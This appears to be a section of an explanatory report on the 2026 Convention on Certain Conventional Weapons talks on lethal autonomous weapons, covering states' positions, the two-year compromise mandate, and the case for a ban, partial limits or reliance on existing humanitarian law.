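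### What happened in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

The chair of the convention's group of government experts told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) defined these as weapons that identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under that draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of the target. An army therefore could not avoid the definition through batch approval, which the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous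 weapons may allow.

Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the final report for affirming that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. But Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on cuts, and the report no longer mentions predictability, reliability or the design and development of the weapons. These cuts matter for the risk of malfunction because nobody can correct a flawed design once the drones are in the air. American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

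The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted formal negotiations on a binding treaty, to be completed within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, puts the number at 130, but in September Human Rights Watch had counted only 76 that were ready to start negotiating.

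Russia held up the conference from the first day. It blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russian delegation stalled deliberately, while the Americans looked for a compromise.

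The United States also opposed a binding treaty. In a working paper of 4 November, described in Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, it proposed that the experts spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. Israel opposed binding rules too. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, although a state risks little by supporting a protocol that another country is certain to block.

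Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that did, but Antena 3 lists them among the opponents. A year earlier, both had co-sponsored a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 states. This makes the IBTimes UK account somewhat more plausible, though governments can support talks and still resist a binding result.

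The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and can recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had recently called for negotiations, as Anews reported.

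The experts must again agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Some observers and former officers therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions secured a treaty this way in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries most able to fight a large war with drones.

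### A ban, partial limits or existing law?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already binds every army. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. In its November paper, the United States argued that autonomous functions can help commanders do this, and that governments can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States also worried a treaty would hold back only the countries that comply. The case for relying on existing law is serious for ordinary attacks. If software recognises tanks more reliably than a tired pilot does, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

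The law does much less to address scale and escalation. A simultaneous attack on a hundred air-defence radars could be lawful and still convince a nuclear power that missiles were about to follow. The law also forbids massacres, but a government willing to kill 100,000 civilians has already decided to break it, and the prohibition does not make the killing any harder to carry out.

A complete ban would in principle address nearly all the dangers. If a person had to choose the target of every attack, the supply of operators would again limit the size of an attack, and opposing forces could not fight faster than people could follow. A simple ban is also easier for soldiers and engineers to understand than a list of permitted settings. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon probably will not know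 who or what it will strike, and a ban would remove that uncertainty.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues agree that it would be best if nobody had developed these weapons, but think it is too late for that. They argue that states tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently inhumane or ineffective. A ban would also have to exempt the automatic guns that protect ships, or navies would reject it. It would be weakest in a crisis, when a country could switch its supervised drones to autonomous mode overnight. A rival that couldn't check whether this had happened might attack first for fear that it had.

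Partial limits are meant to keep the defensive uses and remove the worst ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC both want some autonomous weapons banned and the rest regulated. A ban on targeting people would cover the most frightening kind of mass attack, one on a crowd or an ethnic group. Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. A treaty that turned these limits into a firm cap on each launch would reduce the harm from malfunctions and deliberate massacres. A determined government could still ignore the cap, but it would have to build and rehearse a force that broke the rules, which would give people inside and outside the country more chances to notice.

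Even strong partial limits agreed in Geneva would probably do little to prevent escalation. The September report covers only international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight rather than what starts or widens a war. Rules about patrols that hold fire, or about what to tell a rival after an accident, fit better in an agreement between countries whose forces meet regularly, like the 1972 agreement. The United States and China could sign one without the consent of the convention's other 126 parties, though it would not protect people whose own government used the weapons against them.
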